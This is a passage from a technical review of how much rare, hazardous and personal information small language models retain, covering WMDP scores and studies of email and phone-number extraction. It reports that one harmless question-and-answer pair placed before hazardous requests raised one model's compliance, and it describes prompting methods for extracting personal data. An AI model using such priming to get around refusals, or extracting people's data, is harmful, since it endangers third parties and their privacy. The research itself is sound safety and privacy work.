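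*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports a more gradual pattern. In models with 360 million parameters, accuracy on invented facts rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. These models were about five times larger than the ones that learned nothing after 3,000 exposures, and they only had to choose the right answer from a list. The two results are compatible, but they show that there is no fixed number of repetitions at which a model learns a fact.

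Because of this threshold, a model can learn more facts from less data. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues discarded 44 percent of the 1.28 million biographies and repeated the rest more often. Accuracy rose from near zero to 40 percent. When they discarded only 37.5 percent, accuracy stayed near zero. Adding short records of name, birth date and occupation to real Wikipedia biographies had a similar effect, because each fact then appeared more often in the same amount of text. Adding records equal to 30 percent of the length of the original biographies increased the number of learned facts twentyfold.

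### Why a small model misses facts it has room for

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold as a choice about how to spend limited capacity. A model reduces its average error by storing facts, but also by learning the patterns of ordinary text. Suppose that a fact accounts for a fraction f of everything the model has to predict. Storing one more bit about it then reduces the average error by f. For ordinary text, the researchers assume that the error falls with capacity M as C + A·M⁻ᵅ, a curve that fits many language models. One more bit spent there reduces the error by αA/Mᵅ⁺¹. The fact is worth storing only if

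f > αA/Mᵅ⁺¹

In a small model, M is small and the right-hand side is large, because the model still has many useful patterns to learn. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns, so it gains more by storing rare facts. A model can therefore leave out a fact even if all the facts of that kind would fit in its parameters.

The formula predicts how quickly the threshold frequency falls as models grow. Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 biographies whose frequencies varied widely. They expected the threshold to be inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.283, and measured an exponent of 1.152. At the measured rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. In Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the popularity that a PopQA subject needed for reliable recall also generally fell with size, at a different rate in each family. The formula's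 prediction assumes that training uses capacity optimally, which real training may not do.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied this competition during training. They first trained small networks on 32 numerical tasks, some common and some rare. Each time a rare task appeared, a narrow network learned a little of it, then lost it as updates for the common tasks changed the same parameters. A wider network learned the common tasks well enough that their updates became weak, so what it learned about the rare task survived until the next example and could build up.

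To separate forgetting from frequency, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then showed many of its examples at once, so the total number stayed the same. Longer gaps harmed all the networks, but harmed the narrow ones much more.

The researchers then trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with two artificial tasks inserted, one of which was to compare tokens according to a hidden order. Only the larger models learned the tasks when they appeared rarely in the text. The researchers also measured how much the parameter update from each batch of text overlapped with the direction that would improve the comparison task. In a 20-million-parameter model, updates from unrelated text often overlapped with that direction by chance, while in a 1-billion-parameter model the average overlap was close to zero.

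These tasks follow rules that a model can discover, but a private person's birthplace follows no such rule, so the experiment supports the explanation for facts only indirectly. Wei and colleagues' results on timing add some support, because a model's recall of passages and biographies also declined after they stopped appearing in its training data.

Smith and colleagues propose a different kind of interference, which occurs when a model tries to recall a fact. In their account, the network represents each fact as a direction in a space with N dimensions. At most N directions can be at right angles to one another. A network that stores more facts than that must let them overlap, which researchers call superposition. Reading out fact i then produces

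rᵢ = vᵢ·vᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢ·vⱼ

where vᵢ is the vector for the fact and the sum runs over all the other facts. The first term is the signal and the sum is noise. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 1/32 in 1,024 dimensions and 1/64 in 4,096. If frequent facts have stronger signals and larger models have more dimensions, then rare facts in small models are the first to disappear in the noise.

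This account is consistent with the formula for recall but does not follow from it. Smith and colleagues assume that signal strength, the number of usable dimensions and the frequency of each fact all follow power laws. They can use their data to check only the combined effect of these assumptions, not each one separately. They chose the S-shaped curve for convenience, and their noise estimate leaves out how many other facts compete during recall.

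*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) provides more direct evidence that overlap between facts causes forgetting. Researchers taught models new facts and then tested them on old ones. When the new facts were about subjects named with random strings, which overlap little with real subjects inside the network, the models lost at most 4 percentage points of accuracy on the old facts, even after learning a million new ones. With meaningful names, both overlap and forgetting increased sharply. These experiments involved fine-tuning, so they do not show that overlap explains which facts a model learns in pretraining.

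These explanations matter for privacy because nobody can extract a fact that a small model never stored or has overwritten, but a better prompt or further training may bring out one that is hidden by noise. Gu and colleagues also saw the switch in how well their models predicted the biographies, a more sensitive measure than exact answers, which suggests that models below the threshold had stored very little. By contrast, Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models encode rare facts nearly as often as popular ones but often fail to recall them when asked directly. Small open-weight models with billions of parameters may fall anywhere between these cases.

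## How much rare and hazardous knowledge do today's small models hold?

Downloadable models with fewer than 10 billion parameters can answer most questions about famous facts but very few about obscure ones. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) put 1,400 short factual questions to 201 models and studied the effect of size in 93 open-weight ones, which ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The questions are not multiple choice, and their answers can't be derived from a rule. For example, a model may be able to narrow a university's founding date to about 500 plausible years, but it must still store about 9 bits to give the right one.

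### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li drew 557 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 from records of computer scientists. GPT-5 wrote another 401, most of which turned out to be easy. Most of the remaining 97 were written by hand.

Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six landmark models. Tier 1 holds the questions that Qwen 2.5 0.5B answers correctly, and tier 2 holds those that it misses but Qwen 2.5 7B gets right. Tiers 3 to 6 follow the same pattern with Qwen3 32B, Qwen3 235B, Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion parameters) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed). Tier 7 holds the questions that no landmark answers correctly. Li discarded about 15 percent of candidate questions because a smaller landmark got them right and a larger one did not.

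A tier 1 question asks for the capital of Norway, and a tier 3 question for the year of the Battle of Hastings. Tier 5 includes the founding year of Eliot, a town in Maine, and tier 7 the country in which Tadekho Hill stands (Canada). Another language model grades the answers. Wrong answers and refusals both score zero, and the overall score is the average of the seven tiers. These are the percentages for eight of the 25 models under 10 billion parameters, with one very large model for comparison:

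| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 48 | 23 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 12.5 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 82 | 54 | 13 | 11 | 13 | 8 | 18 | 28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 87 | 60 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95 | 88 | 31 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98 | 79 | 26 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 13 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | 96 | 51 | 26 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 39.2 |
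| Ministral 8B | 97 | 97 | 64 | 34 | 9 | 6 | 14 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (reasoning) | 98 | 95 | 68 | 28 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.6 trillion (reasoning) | 100 | 99 | 97 | 96 | 84 | 46 | 18 | 77.3 |

Across the 93 open models, the line that fits best is

score = 24.2 + 15.9 log₁₀ P

where P is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 16 percentage points. Size explains 91 percent of the variation in scores, a closer fit than the formula for recalling scholarly references achieved. The smallest *Neurograf v1* model, with 160 million parameters, shows how low the ceiling can be. It reached 34 to 38 percent on a four-option quiz early in training and was still at 35.9 percent at the end, when guessing would give 25.

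The sorting into tiers is rough. By definition, Qwen 2.5 7B should fail every tier 3 question, but it scored 31 percent. Landmark models also have an advantage on their own tier. Qwen 2.5 0.5B scored 94 percent on tier 1, while the slightly larger Qwen3 0.6B scored 47 percent.

Scores on the hardest tiers are a poor measure of what a small model has stored, because they can overstate the knowledge of a model that always guesses and understate that of one that declines when unsure. SmolLM2 360M scored as well on tier 7 as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is more than 4,000 times larger. But it declined no questions and got 82 percent wrong, so it evidently guessed at everything. Some answers, such as which country a mountain is in, are easy to guess by luck. Questions about computer scientists also give half credit for naming the right research field, even if the model shows no sign of knowing the person.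 Llama 3.1 8B rarely guessed. On tier 7 it answered 1 percent correctly and 6 percent wrongly, and declined nearly all the rest.

The ranking of two models can also change with the kind of fact. In Smith and colleagues' study of scholarly references, Llama 3.1 8B did far better than Qwen3 8B. On Li's questions, Qwen3 8B scored slightly higher, 42.2 percent against 39.2, but it had the advantage of step-by-step reasoning.

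### Famous people and obscure facts about them

Li also examined which computer scientists 140 models of all sizes recognized. On average, the models recognized researchers with fewer than 100 citations 7 percent of the time and those with at least 10,000 citations 59 percent of the time. Small models alone would do worse. Citations and a related measure of publication record explained only about 35 percent of the differences in recognition between individual researchers.

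Having their name on widely used software seemed to make researchers more recognizable to the models than additional citations did, perhaps because tutorials and documentation repeat the name. At similar citation counts, the models recognized 44.6 percent of researchers with distinctive names and 22.6 percent of those with common East Asian names. This comparison is less exact because some of the citation counts belonged to other people with the same name.

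Models recall some facts about a famous subject better than others. For the most prominent institutions and places, they gave the right name 73 percent of the time but the right founding year only 47 percent. For the most obscure ones, the figures were 30 and 26 percent. Li's explanation is that recall depends on how often the particular fact appears in the training text. Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge, for example, while few include the year it opened. He could not observe these frequencies directly.

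### The errors in the first version

Li originally deducted a point for each wrong answer. His code then raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. This raised the scores of small models most, since many of them guess wrongly on hard questions. As a result, the line relating model size to score was too flat.

The slope mattered because he also used the line in reverse, to estimate the size of models whose developers do not disclose it. The first version put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Two outside researchers reran the analysis and flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. A quarter of the questions about computer scientists used a name shared by at least two researchers with 50 or more citations. When they removed the flagged questions and let tier scores go below zero, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion, with a range from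 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They took the drop as evidence that such estimates are unreliable, and did not claim that 1.5 trillion was the true size.

In the revision, Li credited their check, dropped the penalty and removed 89 questions, but an appendix still gives the old penalty for wrong answers about researchers. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. An AI coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under Li's direction.

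The criticism matters less for the results on small open models, because their sizes are public and don't need to be estimated. Most of the faulty questions were also in the harder tiers, where small models score low anyway. The outside researchers' corrections lowered the estimate for Qwen 2.5 7B only from 9 billion parameters to 8 billion, close to its true size of 7.6 billion. But the estimate for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from about 1 billion to 0.2 billion.

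The slope depends heavily on whether tier scores can fall below zero. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, Li found a gain of 16.5 points per tenfold increase in size when he raised negative tier scores to zero, and 29.5 points when he left them negative. Larger models recall more rare facts under either scoring method.

### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups, called experts, and uses only a few of these groups for each token. The number of parameters active for each token is therefore smaller than the total, and it largely determines how much computation the model needs. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's set, the total number of parameters explained 67 percent of the variation in scores, and the active number explained 41 percent.

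Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion total parameters and 4 billion active, scored 45.2 percent. Gemma 3 27B, which uses all its parameters for every token, scored 46.5 percent, and Gemma 3 4B scored 33.0 percent. The mixture-of-experts model thus recalled about as much as a conventional model of similar total size.

The gap between 67 and 41 percent probably exaggerates the general advantage of total size, because active sizes in the sample fell within a narrow range, which limits how much variation they can explain. The outside researchers' typical error in predicting a model's size was a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones. Still, anyone who judges a model by how fast it runs could badly underestimate how many rare facts it holds.

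### Do newer models store more at the same size?

Small models have improved quickly on tests of reasoning. A proposed regularity called the densing law holds that the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability halves about every 3.5 months. To see whether rare facts follow the same pattern, Li took 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted

score = a + b log₁₀ P + c × months

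where months counts the time to the model's release from January 2024. The coefficient c shows how much better a newer model does than an older one of equal size. With scores expressed as fractions, it came to +0.0013 per month, or 1.6 percentage points a year. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.0004 to +0.0033, so the data are compatible with no improvement at all. The densing law would predict +0.0129 per month, or about 15 points a year.

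A slow improvement is also possible. At the central estimate, a model scores like one nearly 30 percent larger released a year earlier, and at the upper end of the interval, like one almost twice as large. Under the densing law, it would match one about eleven times as large. When Li left out the six models under 1 billion parameters, the estimate rose to +0.0020 per month and was close to statistical significance (p = 0.06). The outside researchers refitted the original data, adjusting for developer and model family and using both scoring methods, and the trend always stayed within 0.004 per month of zero.

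Individual small models fit this pattern fairly well. Llama 3 8B, from 2024, scored 43.8 percent, and Qwen3.5 9B, from 2026, scored 44.1. The Qwen family does seem to have improved, from 34.4 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B to 42.2 for Qwen3 8B. But Qwen 2.5 7B was a landmark, which lowers its score on the tier above its own, and only Qwen3 8B used step-by-step reasoning. Across 30 pairs of models, reasoning raised the score by an average of 2.3 points.

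Tests of other abilities show much faster gains. For models of a given size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month, compared with 0.03 points on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. However, Li had SimpleQA scores for only ten models. The scores come from the developers, who do not publish every result for every model.

The Gemma family shows both trends. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), a report by an independent evaluator, gives Gemma 4 31B a score of 32 on a general index when it answers without step-by-step reasoning. Gemma 3 27B, released about a year earlier, scored 10. On Li's questions, again without reasoning, the two models scored 47.0 and 46.5 percent.

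Li explains the flat trend with information theory, arguing that better training can make a skill more compact, but an arbitrary fact takes up the same number of bits in any model. This would limit only a model with no spare capacity. Gu and colleagues showed that models also miss facts they have room for, so a developer could probably raise a small model's score above the current trend, without making the model larger, by repeating rare facts more often in training.

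Li also did not test some of the newest small models, including K2 Horizon 3.7B and MiniCPM5-2B. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* ranks these two highest on a general index among open models of up to 4 billion parameters.

### A second factual test

AA-Omniscience, another test of factual recall, subtracts points for wrong answers, so scores can be negative. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026), Gemma 4 E4B (8 billion parameters) scored −20 and E2B (5.1 billion) scored −24. The much larger Gemma 4 31B scored −45.

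The small models probably do not know more. If each wrong answer cancels a right one, a model that answers 10 of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly scores −20. A model that answers 20 correctly and 65 wrongly scores −45, although it recalled twice as many facts. A model can therefore improve its score by declining to answer, and the published totals do not separate the effect of declining from knowledge.

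AA-Omniscience results for larger models are similar to Li's. Qwen3.5 27B and a version of GPT-5 both scored 42 on the general index, but on AA-Omniscience Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. Artificial Analysis notes that smaller models are known to score lower on this test, and that more reasoning cannot close the gap.

### What WMDP measures

A public test that measured hazardous knowledge directly would have to publish dangerous answers. Researchers therefore often use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover technical knowledge related to hazardous work, not instructions for carrying it out. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25 percent on average.

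Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, gave the 1,987 cybersecurity questions to four small models before trying to remove any knowledge from them. He compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D, so it could not decline to answer. The table also shows each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 general subjects, and the share of 519 hazardous requests with which it complied:

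| Model | WMDP, cyber part | MMLU | Complied with hazardous requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3% | 73.9% | 22.5% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7% | 58.0% | 98.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.1% | 57.1% | 30.6% |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 38.4% | 52.4% | 78.0% |

All four models did clearly better than chance. If a model had either learned an answer or guessed blindly, a score of 49.3 percent would mean it had learned about 32 percent of the answers, and a score of 38.4 percent about 18 percent. These figures are probably too high, because a model can often rule out one or two options without having learned the right one. With this many questions, each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the difference between SmolLM3 and Gemma means little.

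The four models rank in the same order on WMDP and MMLU. Four is too few to establish a general relationship, but skill at multiple-choice questions may account for part of a WMDP score. Li found that among models of the same size, MMLU scores rose by about 0.6 points a month while recall of rare facts barely changed. A newer small model could therefore score higher on WMDP without storing more hazardous facts.

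### From a test score to practical danger

Choosing the right answer from a list is easier than producing it. A person planning an attack would usually need the model to supply the method, and an error in any one step can make the method fail. If a model gets each step of a ten-step procedure right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right only 35 percent of the time. WMDP does not test accuracy across many steps. Ronchetti points out, though, that recognition is enough for someone who already has a short list of candidates, as it is with private addresses.

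A model can hold hazardous knowledge and still refuse to share it. Qwen3.5-4B had the highest WMDP score but refused most hazardous requests, while SmolLM3-3B complied with almost all of them. The compliance test did not measure whether the answers would work, so it does not show which model is more dangerous. Qwen3.5-4B's refusals were also easy to weaken. In another test, Ronchetti put one harmless question and its answer before each hazardous request, and the model's compliance rose from 17.9 to 37.4 percent.

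A model with a low WMDP score can still be unsafe, because a user can paste a manual or a scientific paper into the prompt, and the model then needs to understand the text rather than recall it. Open models' recent gains have come largely in reasoning and carrying out multi-step tasks, according to Artificial Analysis. Removing hazardous facts from the weights would do little to prevent a model from using those skills on documents the user supplies.

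## How much personal information do small models retain?

Small models can complete some of the email addresses in their training text, and far fewer of the phone numbers. Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from memory. An email address often contains its owner's name, so a model prompted with the name may guess the rest without having seen the address. Two studies from early 2026 reported rates that differ about twentyfold for models of similar size.

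### Real addresses from the Pile

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested six Pythia models on real personal information from the Pile, the public text collection used to train them. They used pattern-matching programs to find email addresses, North American phone numbers and IP addresses. Only about 30 percent of the apparent phone numbers were real, so the researchers checked a sample of matches by hand and kept 483 genuine items. They did the checking themselves to avoid exposing the data to hired workers.

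They used greedy completion. Each model received up to 80 tokens of the text before an item and had to reproduce the whole item exactly:

| Model | Email addresses | IP addresses | Phone numbers | Phone numbers with +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 2.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Pythia 410M | 8.4% | 7.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Pythia 1B | 12.6% | 7.9% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 16.4% | 11.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
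| Pythia 2.8B | 19.6% | 14.2% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 19.6% | 14.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% |

Judging by the percentages, the sample held 214 email addresses, 127 IP addresses and 142 phone numbers. The largest model completed 42 of the email addresses, so its rate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Each phone number rate is based on only one to four completed numbers, which is enough to show that the rate is low but too few to show whether it depends on model size.

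Models also got parts of items right. The largest one produced the correct domain for 31 percent of the email addresses and the correct part before the @ sign for 26 percent. For phone numbers without a country code, it got the area code right in 12 of 61 cases and the remaining digits right in two. An area code can reveal roughly where a person lives, but it is fairly easy to guess from a page that mentions a city.

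The sample covered five kinds of source, including academic text and dialogue, but was not weighted by how many items each kind contains. The rates therefore may not hold for the whole Pile, which contains an estimated 12.6 million email addresses.

### When the prompt contains the answer

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that most completions that reproduce personal data are not memorized. They tested three multilingual mGPT models, with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters; the largest is slightly above the small range. The tests used about 49,000 email addresses and a similar number of phone numbers, in 32 languages. All came from passages that gave a person's name, email address and phone number together in mC4, the public web text the models were trained on.

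Given the 100 tokens before an item, the models completed 0.23, 0.75 and 1.08 percent of the email addresses, in order of size. For phone numbers the rates were 0.03, 0.19 and 0.23 percent.

The researchers then measured how much of each answer the prompt already contained:

overlap = length of the longest run of characters that the answer shares with the prompt / length of the answer

They first convert both texts to lower case and remove spaces and punctuation. For phone numbers, they keep only the digits. For email addresses, they calculate the overlap separately for the part before the @ and for the domain, leaving out endings such as ".com", then average the two, weighted by length.

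Suppose a web page reads "Contact: Jitka Velhartova, email:" and continues with a Gmail address made of her first name and surname. The part before the @ has 15 letters, all of which appear in the prompt in the right order, so its overlap is 1. Four of the five letters in "gmail" appear in a row in the prompt, in "email", so its overlap is 0.8. The overall figure is (15 × 1 + 5 × 0.8) / 20 = 0.95. If the address instead began with ten random characters that matched the prompt no more than one character in a row, the overlap would be (10 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.8) / 15, or 0.33.

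The email addresses that the 13-billion-parameter model completed had an average overlap of 0.90, against 0.50 for those it missed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. The model completed almost no email addresses with an overlap below 0.5. The researchers found that many of the successful phone prompts already contained most of the digits, for example in a fax number or an extension that differed by one or two digits. Half of the model's 118 phone completions came from French pages, where such near-duplicates were common.

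There were a few exceptions. The same model completed one email address from a Belarusian page with no overlap and one phone number from an English page with an overlap of 0.20. These may be memorized, but they are isolated cases among tens of thousands of items.

Luo and colleagues also collected about 16,800 passages whose email addresses did not occur in the training set. At every level of overlap, the models completed these addresses at nearly the same rate as the ones they had trained on. This is better evidence than the averages because it compares addresses that are equally easy to guess.

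The models succeeded even less often when the prompt gave a person's name without the original passage. The 13-billion-parameter model gave the right email address in 0.06 percent of tries, and more than 80 percent of these correct answers were Gmail addresses, most of them close to the owner's name. Only three of the addresses it produced this way were ones it had also completed from the original text. The models' few correct phone numbers were all Russian, and each prompt included an email address containing the number's digits.

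The researchers also asked the models to list email addresses or phone numbers without naming anyone. The largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, about 0.3 percent of what it wrote. Luo and colleagues consider this negligible. Many of the email addresses belonged to offices rather than people. An invented phone number can also match a real one by chance, but the researchers did not estimate how often that would happen.

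### What might reconcile the two studies

Pythia 1.4B completed 16.4 percent of the email addresses it was tested on, while the 1.3-billion-parameter mGPT completed 0.75 percent. The mix of languages in the test does not explain the gap, because mGPT completed only 8 of about 2,000 addresses, or 0.4 percent, from English pages. It may still matter that mGPT was trained on 61 languages with about the same number of parameters.

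Repetition is a more likely cause. The Pile includes code, technical forums and archived email from Enron, where the same address can occur many times. The mC4 passages came from web pages with contact details, some of which may have appeared only once. Neither study counted the copies of each address, although earlier work had found that models are more likely to complete a passage exactly if the training data contains more copies of it.

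The tests also differed in strictness. Luo and colleagues limited outputs to 15 tokens, which may have cut off some long addresses. Subramani and colleagues did not check whether the prompt already contained part of the answer. In an email thread or staff list, the domain and the owner's name often appear just before the address, so some of the Pythia completions were probably guessed or copied from the prompt.

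Another of their results supports the same conclusion. They scored each answer by its similarity to the true item, and Pythia 6.9B's average score barely changed between the halfway point and the end of training. The model goes through the Pile only about once, so at the halfway point it had not yet seen about half of the tested passages. If its answers depended on having seen those passages, the score should have risen. Either the same items also appeared elsewhere, or the prompts accounted for much of the similarity. The score is imprecise, though, since even an invented address shares some characters with the real one.

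Pythia 6.9B completed 14 percent of the IP addresses. It is less likely to have guessed these, because nobody can derive an IP address from a name. However, a server log may list the same address several times, and some addresses are standard settings that appear in many manuals. Phone numbers offer fewer such shortcuts, and both studies found that models rarely complete them.

Luo and colleagues call success at low overlap a necessary condition for a valid claim of memorization. A serious objection to this overlap control is that it removes any memorized addresses that contain a name, along with many guesses. For example, if a model had memorized Velhartová's Gmail address, the control would discard the case, because nearly every page that gives the address also gives her name, which makes the overlap high.

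The comparison with unseen addresses partly answers this objection. If memory had often helped with name-based addresses, the models would have completed those from their training data more often than equally guessable new ones, and they hardly did. The models could still have memorized a few addresses without noticeably changing the average. The result also applies only to mGPT, whose exact completion rates were already low. Settling the question for Pythia would require comparing it with a model of similar size trained on other text, as Carlini and Lee's group compared GPT-Neo with GPT-2 XL. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how many of the 42 email addresses that Pythia 6.9B completed came from memory.

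A model that correctly guesses a person's address exposes it as much as reciting a memorized one would. Removing stored data would not prevent such guesses, just as it would not prevent invented references.

### Facts about people

*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduced WikiMem, a test that ranks the true value of a fact, such as a birthplace or an occupation, against false values drawn from Wikidata.

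The score for one candidate value takes several steps. The tester first puts the person's name and the candidate into a sentence, such as "Jitka Velhartová was born in Brno", and adds up the negative logarithms of the token probabilities. Call this total L(name, value). The lower it is, the more probable the model considers the sentence. The tester then replaces the name with a generic subject such as "this person", and the difference between the two totals shows how much the name helps. Finally, the tester repeats the calculation with scrambled versions of the name and subtracts the average result:

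score = [L(generic, value) − L(name, value)] − average of [L(generic, value) − L(scrambled name, value)]

The first part corrects for values that are common for anyone. The second is meant to correct for clues in how the name looks or sounds. The test ranks the true value among 100 values taken from other people, and counts the fact as memorized for that wording if the true value ranks first. If a person has several occupations, it counts if any of them ranks first.

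The published formula also puts a weight on the second part, which Staufer sets to 1. At that setting the generic terms cancel out, leaving only the difference between the scrambled names and the real one:

score = average L(scrambled name, value) − L(name, value)

Suppose the sentence with Brno totals 28 with Velhartová's name and an average of 31 with scrambled names, so Brno scores 3. The sentence with Prague totals 26 and 27, so Prague scores 1. Brno ranks higher, although the model would be more likely to write the Prague sentence. The test can therefore detect an association that would not show up in an ordinary answer.

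It can also count a guess as memory. A scrambled "Velhartová" may no longer look Czech, and the real name would then raise the score of every Czech city. If Brno is the only Czech city among the candidates, it could rank first even though the model has retained no information about her. Staufer acknowledges that the false values are not equally difficult for every person.

The experiment covered 200 people with Wikidata entries, half well known and half less so, as measured by Wikipedia page views, article length and number of language editions. It tested five properties: occupation, language, birthplace, sex or gender, and citizenship. Each fact appeared in 11 wordings. Llama 3.1 8B had an average memorization rate of 38.8 percent for the well-known people and 22.4 percent for the lesser-known ones. The rates were 29.0 and 13.5 percent for Mistral 7B, and 26.3 and 11.7 percent for Pythia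 6.9B.

Pythia 410M scored only 4.4 percent for the lesser-known group and had memorized no properties for 31 of those 100 people, compared with only three people for Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models did not always score higher. Llama 3.1 70B scored 18.7 percent for the lesser-known group, below the 8B version.

All the models ran at 4-bit precision. Staufer found negligible differences between 4-bit, 16-bit and full precision, but a sharp drop at 2 bits and below. A model compressed to 4 bits to fit on a phone can therefore retain these facts roughly as well as the original.

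These rates use a strict count, which the paper describes inconsistently. One passage defines the rate as the share of wordings for which the true value comes first, while others require all 11 wordings to succeed. Under a lenient count that requires only one successful wording, the rate for well-known people in Llama 3.1 8B rises from 38.8 percent to more than 80 percent for every property.

The lenient count produces more false alarms. A random ranking of 101 candidates puts the true value first about 1 percent of the time, so if the 11 wordings were independent, at least one would succeed by luck in about 10 percent of cases. A lenient success is also less useful to someone who does not already know the answer, because they see up to 11 different top candidates and cannot tell which wording worked. Still, the gap between the two counts is too wide for luck alone to explain, so a model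 that fails one wording may well contain the association.

Everyone in the sample has a Wikidata entry, so somebody has published structured facts about even the lesser-known half. Most private individuals have no entry, and their rates could be much lower. The test cannot easily cover private individuals because it needs a reliable record of the true answers. It also does not cover the facts people might most want to keep private. Citizenship, language and gender are among the easiest properties to guess from a name.

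### Fine-tuning on private records

Hospitals, law firms and companies can fine-tune a small model on their own records without sending the data elsewhere. The records may contain details that never appeared on the web, so any of these details the model can repeat is a new leak. Several 2026 studies measured how this leakage depends on how often records are repeated in training, and their results conflict.

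Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found a strong effect. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on 75,000 ordinary examples, to which they added 800 email addresses and phone numbers in short passages. Each passage appeared between 1 and 50 times. Training went through the data three times, so a model saw even a single copy three times. The researchers then gave the model the text before each address or number and checked whether its greedy answer contained the right value:

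| Model | 1 copy | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.8% | 9.1% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 0.2% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

The rates for a single copy are close to zero, which suggests that the models could hardly ever guess a value from its context. The high rates for values with more copies are therefore good evidence that the models memorized them. Different values appeared at each number of copies, but the researchers ruled this out as the cause of the increase by training Gemma 2 2B on the same 50 values at several frequencies. The model revealed none after one copy, 36 percent after five, 90 percent after ten and 98 percent after fifty.

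Google pretrained VaultGemma with a method that limits how much the model can learn from any one passage. This protects the pretraining data, but Noor and colleagues show that the model can still memorize what a user adds later.

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found a much weaker effect of repetition in real medical data. They fine-tuned models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries to teach them to draft follow-up plans. People's names appeared in the input text but not in the plans the models learned to write.

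For Llama 3.2 1B, the number of times a name occurred in the records explained only 24 percent of the variation in how often the model produced it. A name with 100 more occurrences came up about five more times. The prompts supplied the first letter of a name, and any name from the records counted as a match, even if it belonged elsewhere. The model produced 9,638 matches before fine-tuning and 11,754 afterwards. The original model had presumably never seen the records, so most of the matches must have been common German names that it could guess.

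Under a stricter count, where the prompt gives no first letter and a name must be correct and in the right place, the small models produced almost no names. Llama 3.2 1B produced one before fine-tuning and one after, Llama 3.2 3B produced six both times, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 13 to eight. When the prompt supplied the first letter, Llama 3.2 1B produced 25 correct names before fine-tuning and between 29 and 91 afterwards, depending on the training run.

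More insistent prompts raised the number of matches with any name to about 46,000, and Szep and colleagues conclude that the simpler prompts underestimate memorization. But the model that had not trained on the hospital's records also produced about 46,000 matches, so the extra matches are weak evidence of what the trained model learned from those records.

After training on 2,553 pathology reports, Llama 3.2 1B still produced no correct names under the strict count. On synthetic financial documents, its rate rose only from 10.0 to 11.3 percent. Szep and colleagues attribute the high starting rate to what the model had already learned in pretraining.

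Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, also found no consistent link with repetition. They built medical and legal conversations from real online questions and assigned them to invented people with email addresses, home cities and birth dates. Each person appeared in about 2.6 conversations on average, and no value appeared ten times or more. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, had it produce 50 candidate values for each person, and counted a success if the right value was among them.

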